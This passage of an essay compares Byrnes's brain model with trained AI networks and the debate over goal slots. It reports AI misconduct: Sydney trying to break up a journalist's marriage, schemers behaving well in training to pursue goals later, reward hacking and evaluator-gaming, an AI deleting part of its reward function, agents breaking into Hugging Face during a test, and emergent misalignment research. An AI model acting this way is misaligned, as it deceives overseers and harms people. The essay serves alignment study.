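Much of this evidence concerns connections inside the Learning Subsystem. Pessoa's most striking figure comes from a study of macaques, in which 17 regions of cortex had 92% of all possible connections between them. Byrnes thinks of a thought as a pattern that involves practically every part of the cortex, so he can accept this finding. He also doesn't divide the brain into emotional and cognitive parts, since he puts most of the machinery of learned fear in the Learning Subsystem, along with language. Pessoa's argument therefore weakens the old contrast between passion and reason more than it weakens Byrnes's model.

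Connections that cross between the subsystems are more relevant, but Byrnes's model requires many of them. Its Thought Assessors constantly send predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which constantly send training signals back, so sparse connections would be a problem for the model.

Two parts can also affect each other all the time and still do different jobs. A boiler warms a room, and the warmth makes the thermostat switch the boiler off. Recordings of the two would be closely correlated, and disconnecting either would change how the other behaved, but only the thermostat sets the target temperature. Bechtel's (2023) account of the brain in *Rethinking cognitive architecture* is compatible with this kind of division. He argues that the hypothalamus, brainstem, basal ganglia and neocortex process information in different ways, although they all belong to one network with no single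 hierarchy of control.

Some researchers accept Pessoa's anatomy and still look for distinct systems. *Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* (2020) quotes the conclusion that cognition, emotion and motivation can't be separated, then argues that evolution produced distinct control systems that underlie people's traits. *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience* (2022) describes a clear division of labor within a highly connected brain. Different parts of the periaqueductal gray organize responses to things an animal wants, things it avoids, and conflicts between the two. But the paper treats the periaqueductal gray, hypothalamus and amygdala as one ancient system, so it doesn't divide the brain quite as Byrnes does.

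Evolution also gives a general reason to expect some separation. *Computational animal welfare* (2020) points out that evolution can modify, duplicate or delete one module of a system without wrecking the whole animal. This makes it less surprising that a small group of cells might control hunger, but it doesn't tell us where the boundaries are. The paper acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how modular the human mind is.

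Both views predict dense connections, so counting more of them won't decide between the two. A better experiment would test whether a group of hypothalamic cells follows the same rule in animals that have learned very different things. Experimenters could raise mice in contrasting environments, then give their hunger neurons the same signals about the body's energy supply and the same learned prediction of food. If the neurons responded alike in all the mice, they would be applying a fixed rule, however many other regions they were connected to. If their responses depended heavily on each mouse's history, the rule would be partly learned, and Pessoa would be closer to the truth.

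The evidence favors a fixed rule for hunger, because activating hunger neurons makes untrained mice eat. The evidence for a fixed rule is weaker for the hypothalamic cells that come to distinguish male from female mice only with social experience. The experiment would be difficult because it requires controlling every important signal that reaches the cells, and there could be many, given the anatomy Pessoa describes.

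Pessoa might not object to Byrnes's division if Byrnes made only modest claims for it. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, Pessoa thinks there may be several ways to divide the brain into networks, each useful for a different purpose. Sorting regions by whether they learn from scratch could be one of them. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* (2023) calls Pessoa's own framework generally accurate but says it offers few new insights into the principles of network behavior or how to quantify it. Without such principles, almost any pattern of activity could count as another coalition. Pessoa gives good reasons to distrust a simple map of functions, but he doesn't show that the hypothalamus and cortex do the same job.

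### Emotions as learned categories

Lisa Feldman Barrett's objection starts from emotions. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes an emotion out of two components, which *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) calls core affect and emotional categorization. Core affect is a general feeling that comes from the state of the body. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion* (2024) gives it two dimensions, how pleasant the feeling is and how aroused the person is. In categorization, the brain interprets that feeling in light of the situation.

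Suppose someone's heart is racing and their stomach is tight. Their brain might categorize these sensations as fear before a speech and as excitement before a wedding. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) explains that people learn the concepts used to do this from their own past experiences, from other people, or both. On this theory, there is no innate fear circuit for frightening events to trigger.

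Part of Barrett's evidence is that brain imaging has failed to find such circuits. *Understanding Emotions* (2021) reports that studies of anger, happiness, sadness and disgust found activity in widely different places. It also mentions that S.M., the woman without an amygdala, can still recognize fearful faces in some circumstances, which would be surprising if the amygdala were the brain's center for fear.

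If people were born with only a sense of pleasant and unpleasant and a level of arousal, Byrnes's long list of innate drives would be wrong. People would have to learn what to fear, whom to care for and what to resent, and the Steering Subsystem would contribute little to the differences between motives.

Byrnes replies that innate reactions don't have to match English emotion words one to one. He suggests that few people expect them to, although Barrett spends hundreds of pages of *How Emotions Are Made* arguing against the idea. In his model, guilt is a learned concept, like debt. Several innate circuits might contribute to what English speakers call guilt, and some of the same circuits might contribute to love or embarrassment. Byrnes can therefore agree with Barrett that emotion categories are learned and still hold that innate circuits make some experiences attractive and others unpleasant.

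This is a good answer to the evidence from imaging. Fear of a snarling dog, fear of heights and fear of failing an exam may depend on different innate reactions, so a study that averages them together might not find a single location for fear. Scanners also measure changes in blood supply across blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, so a human scan could easily miss a group as small as the hunger neurons that make a well-fed mouse eat.

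The remaining disagreement is about how many innate signals the brain has. Two dimensions seem too few to explain the salt experiment with rats, which requires some signal specific to salt. However, Barrett can appeal to more than two dimensions, because she also thinks the brain constantly predicts what the body will need. She could say that the rats' behavior depended on a prediction about sodium. That would bring her view close to Byrnes's, unless she also claimed that the rats had to learn that a body short of sodium needs salt.

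*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) raises a different problem for Barrett. It defends the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory, in which rewards and punishments supply the goals of animals' actions, and objects that Barrett's theory isn't based on rewards and punishments. Explaining how a racing heart comes to count as fear doesn't explain why a frightened person wants to leave. According to the 2024 paper on emotion data, the evidence for her theory also relies heavily on studies of what emotion words mean. Such studies can show that people learn to classify their feelings, but not whether the underlying reactions are innate.

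### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is more radical because it doesn't use reward. It holds that an animal has expectations about the states it will occupy and acts to make them come true. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) applies this to the inside of the body. The brain's model of the body and its surroundings sends predictions to the reflexes that control the organs, and these reflexes change the body to match the predictions. If the brain predicts a temperature of 37°C and the body is at 36°C, shivering warms the body to 37°C.

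*Increasing Our Insular World View* explains that the brain can remove a mismatch between a prediction and its sensory input either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. Revising a prediction looks like learning a fact, and acting on one looks like pursuing a goal, but both start with a probability that the brain assigns to some state. If preferences and beliefs are both just probabilities, the brain may seem unable to store them separately.

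The mathematics doesn't support that conclusion. When an agent has to choose between plans, active inference gives each plan a score called expected free energy, and the agent favors the plan with the lowest score. In one common form, it is:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[information gain]

- π is the plan, and o is an outcome it might lead to.
- P(o | C) is the probability that the agent's preferences, C, assign to that outcome. A preferred outcome has a high probability.
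- E is the average over the outcomes the agent forecasts if it follows the plan.
- Information gain is how far an outcome would shift the agent's beliefs about things it can't observe directly.

The first term is therefore low when a plan will probably lead to preferred outcomes, and the second lowers the score of plans from which the agent would learn something.

Suppose an animal's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to finding food and 0.1 to finding none. It can visit a familiar patch, where it finds food 80% of the time by chance and has nothing left to learn. Or it can visit an unfamiliar burrow that either always has food or never does, and the two are equally likely. A single visit would show which is true, and that information is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

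| Plan | Forecast chance of food | Cost from preferences | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patch | 80% | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar burrow | 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The animal narrowly prefers the burrow, even though it is less likely to find food there.

The example uses two probabilities of food at the patch, a forecast of 80% and a preference of 90%, and the agent needs both. Someone on the way to a painful dental appointment is nearly certain of pain but doesn't prefer it, and the theory couldn't describe that dread if forecast and preference were the same number.

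Because preferences and forecasts are separate, one can change without the other. If somebody reversed the animal's preferences, so that finding food had a probability of 0.1, the score of the familiar patch would rise from 0.54 to 1.86 and the animal would avoid it, even though it would still forecast food there 80% of the time. In many computer versions of active inference, programmers enter C as a list of numbers separate from the tables that describe how the world works. Such an agent recalculates G for every choice, so a new preference takes effect at once. This gives it something much closer to a goal slot than AlphaZero has.

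Active inference therefore keeps the distinction between wanting and believing by treating wants as a special set of expectations. It also has to explain why those expectations don't change with experience as others do. If an animal's expectation of being at 37°C changed with the evidence, a cold animal would come to expect to be cold and stop shivering.

The theory's usual answer involves precision, a measure of how much confidence the brain places in a signal. Suppose the brain combines its expectation of 37°C with a reading of 35°C from the body. If the expectation gets nine times the weight of the reading, the result is (9 × 37 + 35)/10 = 36.8°C, and the brain continues to expect warmth. Giving the reading nine times the weight instead produces 35.2°C, which is close to what the body reported. Seth and Friston suggest that precision may correspond to neuromodulation, in which chemicals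 such as dopamine adjust how strongly neurons respond.

A genetically set expectation that resists contrary evidence and makes the animal act is very similar to an innate drive. The more substantial disagreement with Byrnes is about where such expectations are. Seth and Friston emphasize agranular cortex, which lacks a distinct layer of small cells found in most of the neocortex, whereas Byrnes would look in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Cats raised without a cortex kept their basic drives, so at least some of the fixed expectations must be outside the cortex.

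The theory blurs the distinction more when a preference is learned. A person who expects to be honest may tell the truth partly because lying would contradict that expectation. A single learned belief then seems to work as both a forecast and a goal. But the forecast and the goal can differ even when the preference is learned, as when someone who is giving up smoking fully expects to fail and keeps trying.

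### Which side owns curiosity

The animal in the example chose the burrow because active inference's formula includes a preference for information. Byrnes has to explain curiosity another way, and he tentatively lists it among the innate drives, which puts it in the Steering Subsystem. But to detect a surprise, the brain has to compare what happened with what it predicted, and most of its predictions come from the Learning Subsystem.

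AI researchers have built curiosity into their programs in a way that makes the problem easier to see. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that learns only from points rarely gets any, so it has almost nothing to learn from. One remedy is to add a reward for surprise:

r = points + η × prediction error

The prediction error measures how badly the program's world model predicted what came next, and η is a fixed weight. If the program enters a new room with an error of 0.7 and η is 0.5, it earns a bonus of 0.35. After several visits, the error might fall to 0.1 and the bonus to 0.05. If η were −0.5, every surprise would bring a penalty, and the program would learn to stay where it was.

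The world model produces the error, but the sign of the weight η determines whether the program seeks or avoids surprises. Byrnes makes the same point by distinguishing between learning from errors and wanting to avoid them. People like novelty, which suggests a positive weight. They also sometimes dislike being confused, which suggests a negative one, though Byrnes thought other motives might explain the dislike.

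The brain's equivalent of η might be one of the connections from the cortex to the circuits that calculate reward. Byrnes admits that labeling them as cortex or brainstem is "a little bit arbitrary".

Byrnes's rule about learning from scratch suggests a less arbitrary answer. If the connection makes novelty rewarding before the animal has learned that exploring is useful, it doesn't learn from scratch, so it belongs to the Steering Subsystem wherever it is in the brain. But if the Steering Subsystem can include connections inside the cortex, Byrnes faces the same problem as with the amygdala. Unless he names the steering structures in advance, the claim that every goal starts in the Steering Subsystem becomes true by definition.

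Curiosity is a harder case for the test of independent change. MuZero gets the same reward for winning at chess however much it has learned, but an animal's curiosity reward shrinks as it learns. A maze that first attracted the animal may later bore it, although neither the maze nor the innate rule has changed. An experimenter could in principle change η without changing what the animal knows, but couldn't teach the animal the maze without also changing how much it wanted to explore there. The animal's desire to explore therefore depends on what it knows, even if the two subsystems are perfectly distinct.

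Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone could direct learning. He imagines an AI that ignores people and spends eternity finding patterns in clouds, or in the endlessly new output of a simple mathematical rule it runs internally. He suspects that the brain also needs innate circuits that draw attention to things like faces and speech. The brainstem can detect these without a learned world model, so this part of curiosity is easier to assign to the Steering Subsystem.

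He also thinks an AI might need the innate drive only early in its training. Once it had learned that new information tends to be useful, it could look for information as a means to other ends. If the same is true of people, a scientist's curiosity may be partly a learned strategy. Like a concern for fairness, it would then have an innate origin and much of its content in the Learning Subsystem.

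An experiment on young mice could help settle which subsystem contains the innate part of the preference for novelty. Researchers could silence the connections from the cortex to the cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem that seem to make novelty rewarding, then carry the mice through some arms of a maze and check that they had learned the layout. If the mice learned normally but no longer preferred the unexplored arms, their preference for novelty would depend on those connections, as Byrnes expects. If they still preferred the unexplored arms, and the researchers could rule out other routes to the Steering Subsystem, then the cortex or striatum would be making novelty attractive by itself, and at least one goal would start in the Learning Subsystem.

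## Comparing the brain with trained AI networks

To find out where the brain's rewards come from, neuroscientists have to silence cells and watch what animals stop wanting. This is easy to find out for an artificial network, because programmers wrote the code that calculates the reward. It is much harder to tell where a trained network represents its goals, or whether it represents them in any one place.

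### The argument against a goal slot

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope mainly dispute the counting argument, which holds that AIs will probably scheme because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Their case against a goal slot is a fallback, which Belrose later called "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still find the counting argument persuasive.

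Belrose and Pope make the engineering claim that training is unlikely to produce a separable part that holds a goal. They also make a philosophical claim, which they call goal reductionism. On this view, an AI has no true underlying goal, only learned habits that different situations activate, which people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal.

The engineering claim depends on how training changes a network. Suppose a language model answers a question and a program scores the answer. A simple reinforcement learning rule then adjusts the network as follows:

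θ ← θ + α × A × ∇ log π(answer)

- θ stands for all the network's connection strengths, or weights.
- π(answer) is the probability that the network gave to that answer.
- ∇ log π(answer) is the direction in which to move each weight to make the answer more likely.
- A, the advantage, is how much better the answer scored than usual.
- α is the learning rate.

Training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The reward affects only the size and sign of the change, which generally involves weights throughout the network. No step copies the reward code, or a description of it, into a separate part of the network.

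A network might still develop such a part because it was useful. Belrose and Pope think this would be too inefficient, and quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge on why. A system that could pursue any goal in its slot would have to learn and keep information that its current goal doesn't require, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. For example, a chess program that might be told at any moment to lose its queen would need to understand many positions that a program trained to win can ignore.

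A commenter on the essay replied that a system trained as a whole can still become modular, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they ended up very modular. A co-author answered that modularity was too vague a concept to be useful. That answer is weak for the brain, because experimenters can make a full mouse eat by activating a few hundred hunger neurons. The commenter also thought the essay's conclusion about goals was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

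Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system might not describe what the system pursues. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, scores each plan with a program trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the hospital would pick one that exploits a flaw in the scoring program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

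Byrnes accepts much of this. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), he warns that maximizing the output of a learned classifier leads to "pathological craziness". Belrose and Pope take the example to show that an inner objective needn't produce cunning plans, but Byrnes worries about an agent that pursues the same kind of nonsense and is capable of running a large company. In either case, a part can have a large effect on behavior without the system having the goal that the part's label suggests.

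The philosophical claim has less bearing on architecture. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, and they deny that the frog has an inner goal precise enough to settle it. The same could be said of the midbrain circuit that makes a mouse run from an expanding dark disc, since nothing in the circuit determines whether the goal is to escape hawks or dark shapes. Yet the circuit is a distinct group of cells that experimenters can silence, so a source of goals can be physically separate even if nobody can say exactly what those goals are.

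The dispute has continued since the release of GPT-5 in 2025. One reviewer gave the essay a score of +9, then lowered it to +1 after Byrnes objected in a comment. Byrnes argued that a capable schemer could have any goal and still behave well in training, because good behavior would be the best way to get what it wanted later. To show that such a design could be simple, he imagined a program that reads "The goal is" and then whatever random data comes next in its memory. That program has a literal goal slot, so the example shows only what might follow if training produced one. Byrnes also conceded that counting arguments carry negligible weight if deliberate deception is ruled out for other reasons, and he wasn't sure that this was a good way to think about today's best language models.

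### Matching the parts

Byrnes also describes a slot, but his is in the training program. In the January 2026 revision of his series, he says that programmers of brain-like AI will have "a reward function slot in their source code". Changing what is in this slot changes what the AI learns from then on, whereas changing what is in the slot Carlsmith described would immediately change what a finished AI pursues.

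The table matches the parts of Byrnes's model with those of a language model.

| Job | Brain, according to Byrnes | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score what happens | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Answer-checking code, human raters or a second model, all outside the network |
| Predict how good a plan will be | Mostly the striatum | Often no separate part; some training methods add one and discard it afterwards |
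| Know about the world | Mostly the cortex | The weights |
| Hold learned concerns, such as fairness | Cortex and striatum | The weights |

The comparison with a textbook agent works least well in the second row. One popular training method, GRPO, doesn't use a learned value function. Instead, the model answers the same question several times. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

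*RL in Name Only* (2025) criticizes how researchers set up this kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually acts in a situation that also changes for other reasons, as a chessboard does when the opponent moves. Language model training often treats the text so far as the situation, and that text consists largely of the model's own earlier actions. According to the paper, this makes the problem such a simple special case that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. The criticism applies less to a model that uses tools, because a website or a computer can respond in ways the model didn't choose.

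The reward for a language model may also combine many objectives. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, note that it is often hard to tell which behaviors a complex reward signal encourages. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses a greedy search to build a short weighted list of objectives, written in ordinary language, that approximates the signal. The reward code, like the hypothalamus, may therefore have no single objective. The list describes the reward signal but does not show what the network has learned from it.

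### Goals without a reward

The largest mismatch is that a language model gets most of its abilities by imitation. It first learns, without any reward, to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, and its predictions then become its output.

In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes says Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, had no reinforcement learning when it appeared in 2023. Sydney picked fights, showed pride, jealousy and spite, and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. MuZero would never have behaved so purposefully if its reward had always been zero. Whether or not Sydney wanted anything, its goal-like behavior did not originate in a reward function, so the reward code fails the origin test for language models, even though the Steering Subsystem probably passes it for people.

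This doesn't refute Byrnes's account of the brain, because he thinks that brains never learn in this way. In a language model, learning what people do next and learning to do it are the same process, which he calls a magical transmutation of observations into behavior. When a person sees somebody put on a coat, seeing it doesn't move the person's own arms.

In a comment on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes gives the example of a model trained only on text, which may well continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. He doesn't count this as a true goal, but once the model can use tools, the same prediction can become an action. The model's knowledge of what cold people do and its tendency to do it would then depend on the same weights. This supports Belrose and Pope's view better than any evidence from the brain does.

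Byrnes has tried to estimate how much reward adds after imitation. Companies now emphasize reward training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model may get a single pass or fail after a very long attempt, whereas a model learning from text gets feedback on every word. Byrnes suggests that even if half of the computing went into reward training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

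Byrnes also gives a made-up example. Suppose a random network has about 1 chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing some task, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reward then raises it to 90%. Imitation doubles the chance of success about 322 times and reward about 10 times, so by this measure, Byrnes says, imitation contributes far more than reward.

But a small amount of information can matter a great deal. A commenter pointed out that pretraining supplies facts that have no bearing on whether a model is safe, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while reward may shape the model's goals and how it reasons. Byrnes basically agreed, but added that the goals also come partly from human text. His own model also implies that size is a poor guide to importance, because it holds that a small part of the brain is the source of everything a person wants.

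### What the brain adds to the argument

The brain gives some support to the idea that an agent's knowledge and goals can be separate. The cortex is the part most like a trained network, and in Byrnes's model it has no goals until another structure evaluates its thoughts. When rats suddenly needed sodium, they reversed their attitude to the salt lever but still knew which lever was which. Anyone who thinks general intelligence must blend goals and knowledge completely has to explain that result.

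Belrose and Pope use the brain for the opposite purpose. They say isolated areas of cortex are a relevant comparison for trained networks, and that a person's language areas don't pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden objective. Byrnes could agree about the language areas. But even if cortex schemes only when it is connected to a hypothalamus, someone who plans to build the equivalent of both still has reason to worry.

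Adult concerns are a much better example for the critics. A person's wish to divide a bonus fairly involves a concept in the cortex and learned connections in the striatum, mixed in with everything else the person has learned. A surgeon couldn't replace that wish with another. A trained network is similar, because rewards during training changed the same weights that store its knowledge.

The brain also fits Millidge's point about the resources needed to handle every possible goal. Its innate circuits apply a limited set of rules, and the learned values they train are specialized for the life the animal leads. This takes fewer resources than a goal slot that accepts anything, and it explains why rats trained while thirsty can keep working for a drink they no longer need.

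One reason the brain has a separate source of reward doesn't apply to artificial networks. The genome can't specify which cells will represent debt or fairness, so evolution had to work through circuits that could be specified in advance. Gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network directly, so it doesn't need to build a separate source of reward inside the network. The fact that evolution built one is therefore weak evidence that training would do the same.

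A language model's reward code also doesn't run when the model is used, so changing that code after release wouldn't change the model's behavior. The hypothalamus, by contrast, can override a learned valuation at the moment of choice, as it seems to do when someone feels sick outside a bakery. Brains also keep receiving reward throughout life, whereas a released language model normally has fixed weights.

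### Goals and character inside networks

Researchers can look inside a network for parts that work like goals, and some of the clearest results come from small game-playing programs. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. It was still skilled at the game but seemed to have learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

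In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a neural network that moved a mouse through mazes to find cheese. They found eleven channels, or sets of units, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went without retraining the network. These channels are closer to a goal slot than Belrose and Pope's argument suggests. But the control was incomplete, and the channels could be set to only one kind of goal, a location in the maze.

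Language models have something more like an adjustable character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure computer code without warning them. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Yet on a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned how to write such code and also something about what kind of character would write it.

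In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns. They compared the patterns before and after the harmful training and found that one, which they called a toxic persona, had the strongest influence on the behavior. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behavior. So few examples could hardly have taught the model its values from scratch, which suggests the better character was still available in the weights.

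Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, identified a direction in the activity of one badly behaved version of a model, then removed it from other versions trained on different harmful data. This greatly reduced their bad behavior too. If each version had mixed its character into its knowledge in a completely different way, removing the same direction should not have worked.

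The most direct test of independent change comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, who studied two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. For each trait, such as evil, flattery or making up facts, they prompted a model to show the trait in some answers and avoid it in others. They then averaged the network's internal activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

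v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result, v, is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The effect is immediate, as the strict form of the test requires. When further training made a model more evil or more flattering, its activity usually moved along the corresponding vector, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

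The vectors were not fully separate from the model's knowledge. Subtracting a vector after harmful training reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics. The researchers got better results by adding the vector during the harmful training. The training then pushed the model less toward the trait, and the model kept more of its general ability once they removed the vector.

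Changing a model's character therefore doesn't have to destroy its knowledge, but how much it retains depends on the method, and MMLU is a coarse measure. A persona vector also represents a trait rather than an objective. Making a model more flattering doesn't give it a goal, and nobody has shown that researchers can encode an arbitrary goal in a single vector and have the model pursue it competently.

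It is also unclear whether the vectors separate caring about something from understanding it. Researchers could subtract the vector for evil and ask the model to predict what a cruel character in a novel will do next. If the model's own behavior improved and its predictions stayed accurate, its knowledge of cruelty would be at least partly separate from its disposition to be cruel. If its behavior improved but its predictions got worse, the vector would probably encode both.

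Researchers have also looked for units that resemble the brain's reward system. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of units whose activity reflects how likely the model is to succeed at its current task, and others that resemble dopamine neurons because they respond when the result differs from that expectation. But interfering with the first set impaired the model's reasoning. Such units also correspond to a value function rather than a reward function, so finding them does not reveal a source of goals, just as finding learned values in the striatum does not.

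Context makes all these results harder to interpret. Byrnes argues that training with human raters encourages flattery, training with automatic checkers encourages finding loopholes, and training with a second model as judge encourages trickery. A model trained with both checkers and judges may try to work out which one is evaluating it and behave accordingly. If so, researchers who measure a trait in one setting may miss quite different behavior in another. Byrnes leaves open whether any deeper motivation lies behind these behaviors.

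The experiments are evidence against the view that goals and character are spread so evenly through a network that nobody can change them separately, but they don't show that there is a goal module. A reader of Byrnes's post on imitative learning posted a message in the comments from the researcher Ekdeep Singh, who said that, at a high level, later training changes little in a model and barely affects its predictions on the kind of text it first learned from. This is what we would expect if later training mostly selected among characters and skills that the model had already learned by imitation.

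### Building the split on purpose

Engineers don't have to wait for training to separate goals from knowledge, because they can design a system that way. LeCun's 2022 proposal is the best-known example. His machine would have a world model that predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module that rates those results. The cost has a fixed part and a trainable part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

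Here s is a predicted state of the world. IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and learning can't change. It might penalize damage to the machine or a low battery. TC comes from a trainable critic, which predicts the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. The machine simulates several sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a household robot can cross a wet floor or go around it. Crossing uses little battery, so its intrinsic cost is 0.1, but the critic has learned that wet floors lead to falls and adds 0.7. Going around has an intrinsic cost of 0.3, and the critic adds nothing. The totals are 0.8 and 0.3, so the robot goes around. If the engineers then strengthened the robot's casing and removed damage from the intrinsic cost, the critic would still add 0.7 and the robot would keep avoiding wet floors until the critic had learned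 from new experience.

LeCun's design would therefore pass the origin test and the loose form of the test of independent change. It would pass the strict form only for results that the robot predicts in its imagined sequences, because the fixed cost applies directly to those. Hungry, thirsty and sodium-starved rats show much the same pattern. LeCun also includes a component that adjusts the weights on different costs to suit the task, much as a fever might change how much a person minds the cold.

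A separate module doesn't make the design safe. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun hadn't worked out which fixed cost functions would make such a machine care about people. In his July 2026 post on RL and search, he adds a problem that any design with a learned value function could have. A part of the reward function that has never been triggered has had no influence on the AI's goals. A sufficiently capable AI might delete that part before it ever had an effect, and so never acquire the goal, even if the engineers had specified it correctly.

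### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI systems to have an explicit reward function and to choose their actions by reinforcement learning, planning or both. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says he belongs to a small group who think AI research will return to such agents, which were prominent in the 2010s. He names LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver as others who expect this. Sutton and Silver are leading reinforcement learning researchers, and Silver led the work on AlphaZero.

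Their agreement is some evidence, but people who have spent their careers on an approach tend to believe in its future. Byrnes has a more specific reason, which is that he thinks humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". Human societies developed language, science and a global economy without copying them from anyone, whereas a language model needs human writing to start from.

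He compares how AlphaZero and language models become skilled. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, yet in training runs of up to 72 hours it surpassed what players had learned about chess and Go over centuries. A language model first learns what humans already know, and reward then improves it slightly.

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work, is more cautious about the forecast. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, and he expects they can learn something about these from the brain. But he notes that many researchers believe large language models can succeed without continual learning or a world model built into their design. If they are right, he says, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain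 steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent machine.

The main argument against Byrnes is the recent record of language models, which were built without anyone having to write down a set of innate drives. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought him out after being surprised at how capable Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had become while remaining friendly and easy to correct. Language models have also produced new results in mathematics, including one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.

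Byrnes replies that mathematicians can understand such results quickly with concepts they already have or can find in textbooks. He compares this to learning a stranger's name and contrasts it with spending years on a new branch of mathematics. The distinction is real, but it sets a much higher standard. Very few human mathematicians have created a new branch of the subject, and those who did began with what others had taught them.

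The effect of reward on language models is also in dispute. Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can discover solutions that were entirely absent from the original model. Byrnes doubts that they proved this. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the original model has a 10% chance of getting each step right. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in any practical test it will seem unable to solve the problem. If reward raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

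That is a good explanation of how an apparently new ability could come from old ones, but it also weakens the case for a permanent limit. If combining familiar steps more reliably can let a model solve a previously impossible problem a third of the time, it is hard to know in advance which problems will remain impossible.

Byrnes says he finds it tricky to make concrete predictions from the limit he believes in. He gave his clearest example so far in the January 2026 revision of his series, where he said that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If a system trained mainly by imitation did this, it would be strong evidence against his forecast.

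A mixture may be more likely than either extreme. Companies keep adding reinforcement learning to models first trained by imitation, and Byrnes expects this to dilute the human-like niceness they got from imitation. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Byrnes would expect this from systems that had learned to satisfy automatic checkers.

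But more reward in training wouldn't by itself give a language model anything like a hypothalamus. The checker would still be outside the network, and whatever the model had learned to pursue would still be in its weights. Byrnes's comparison with the brain would be much closer if developers kept a reward function running alongside the finished system to evaluate each plan before the system acted. An engineer could then change that function and see whether the system's choices changed at once, as the rats' did, or only after further training.
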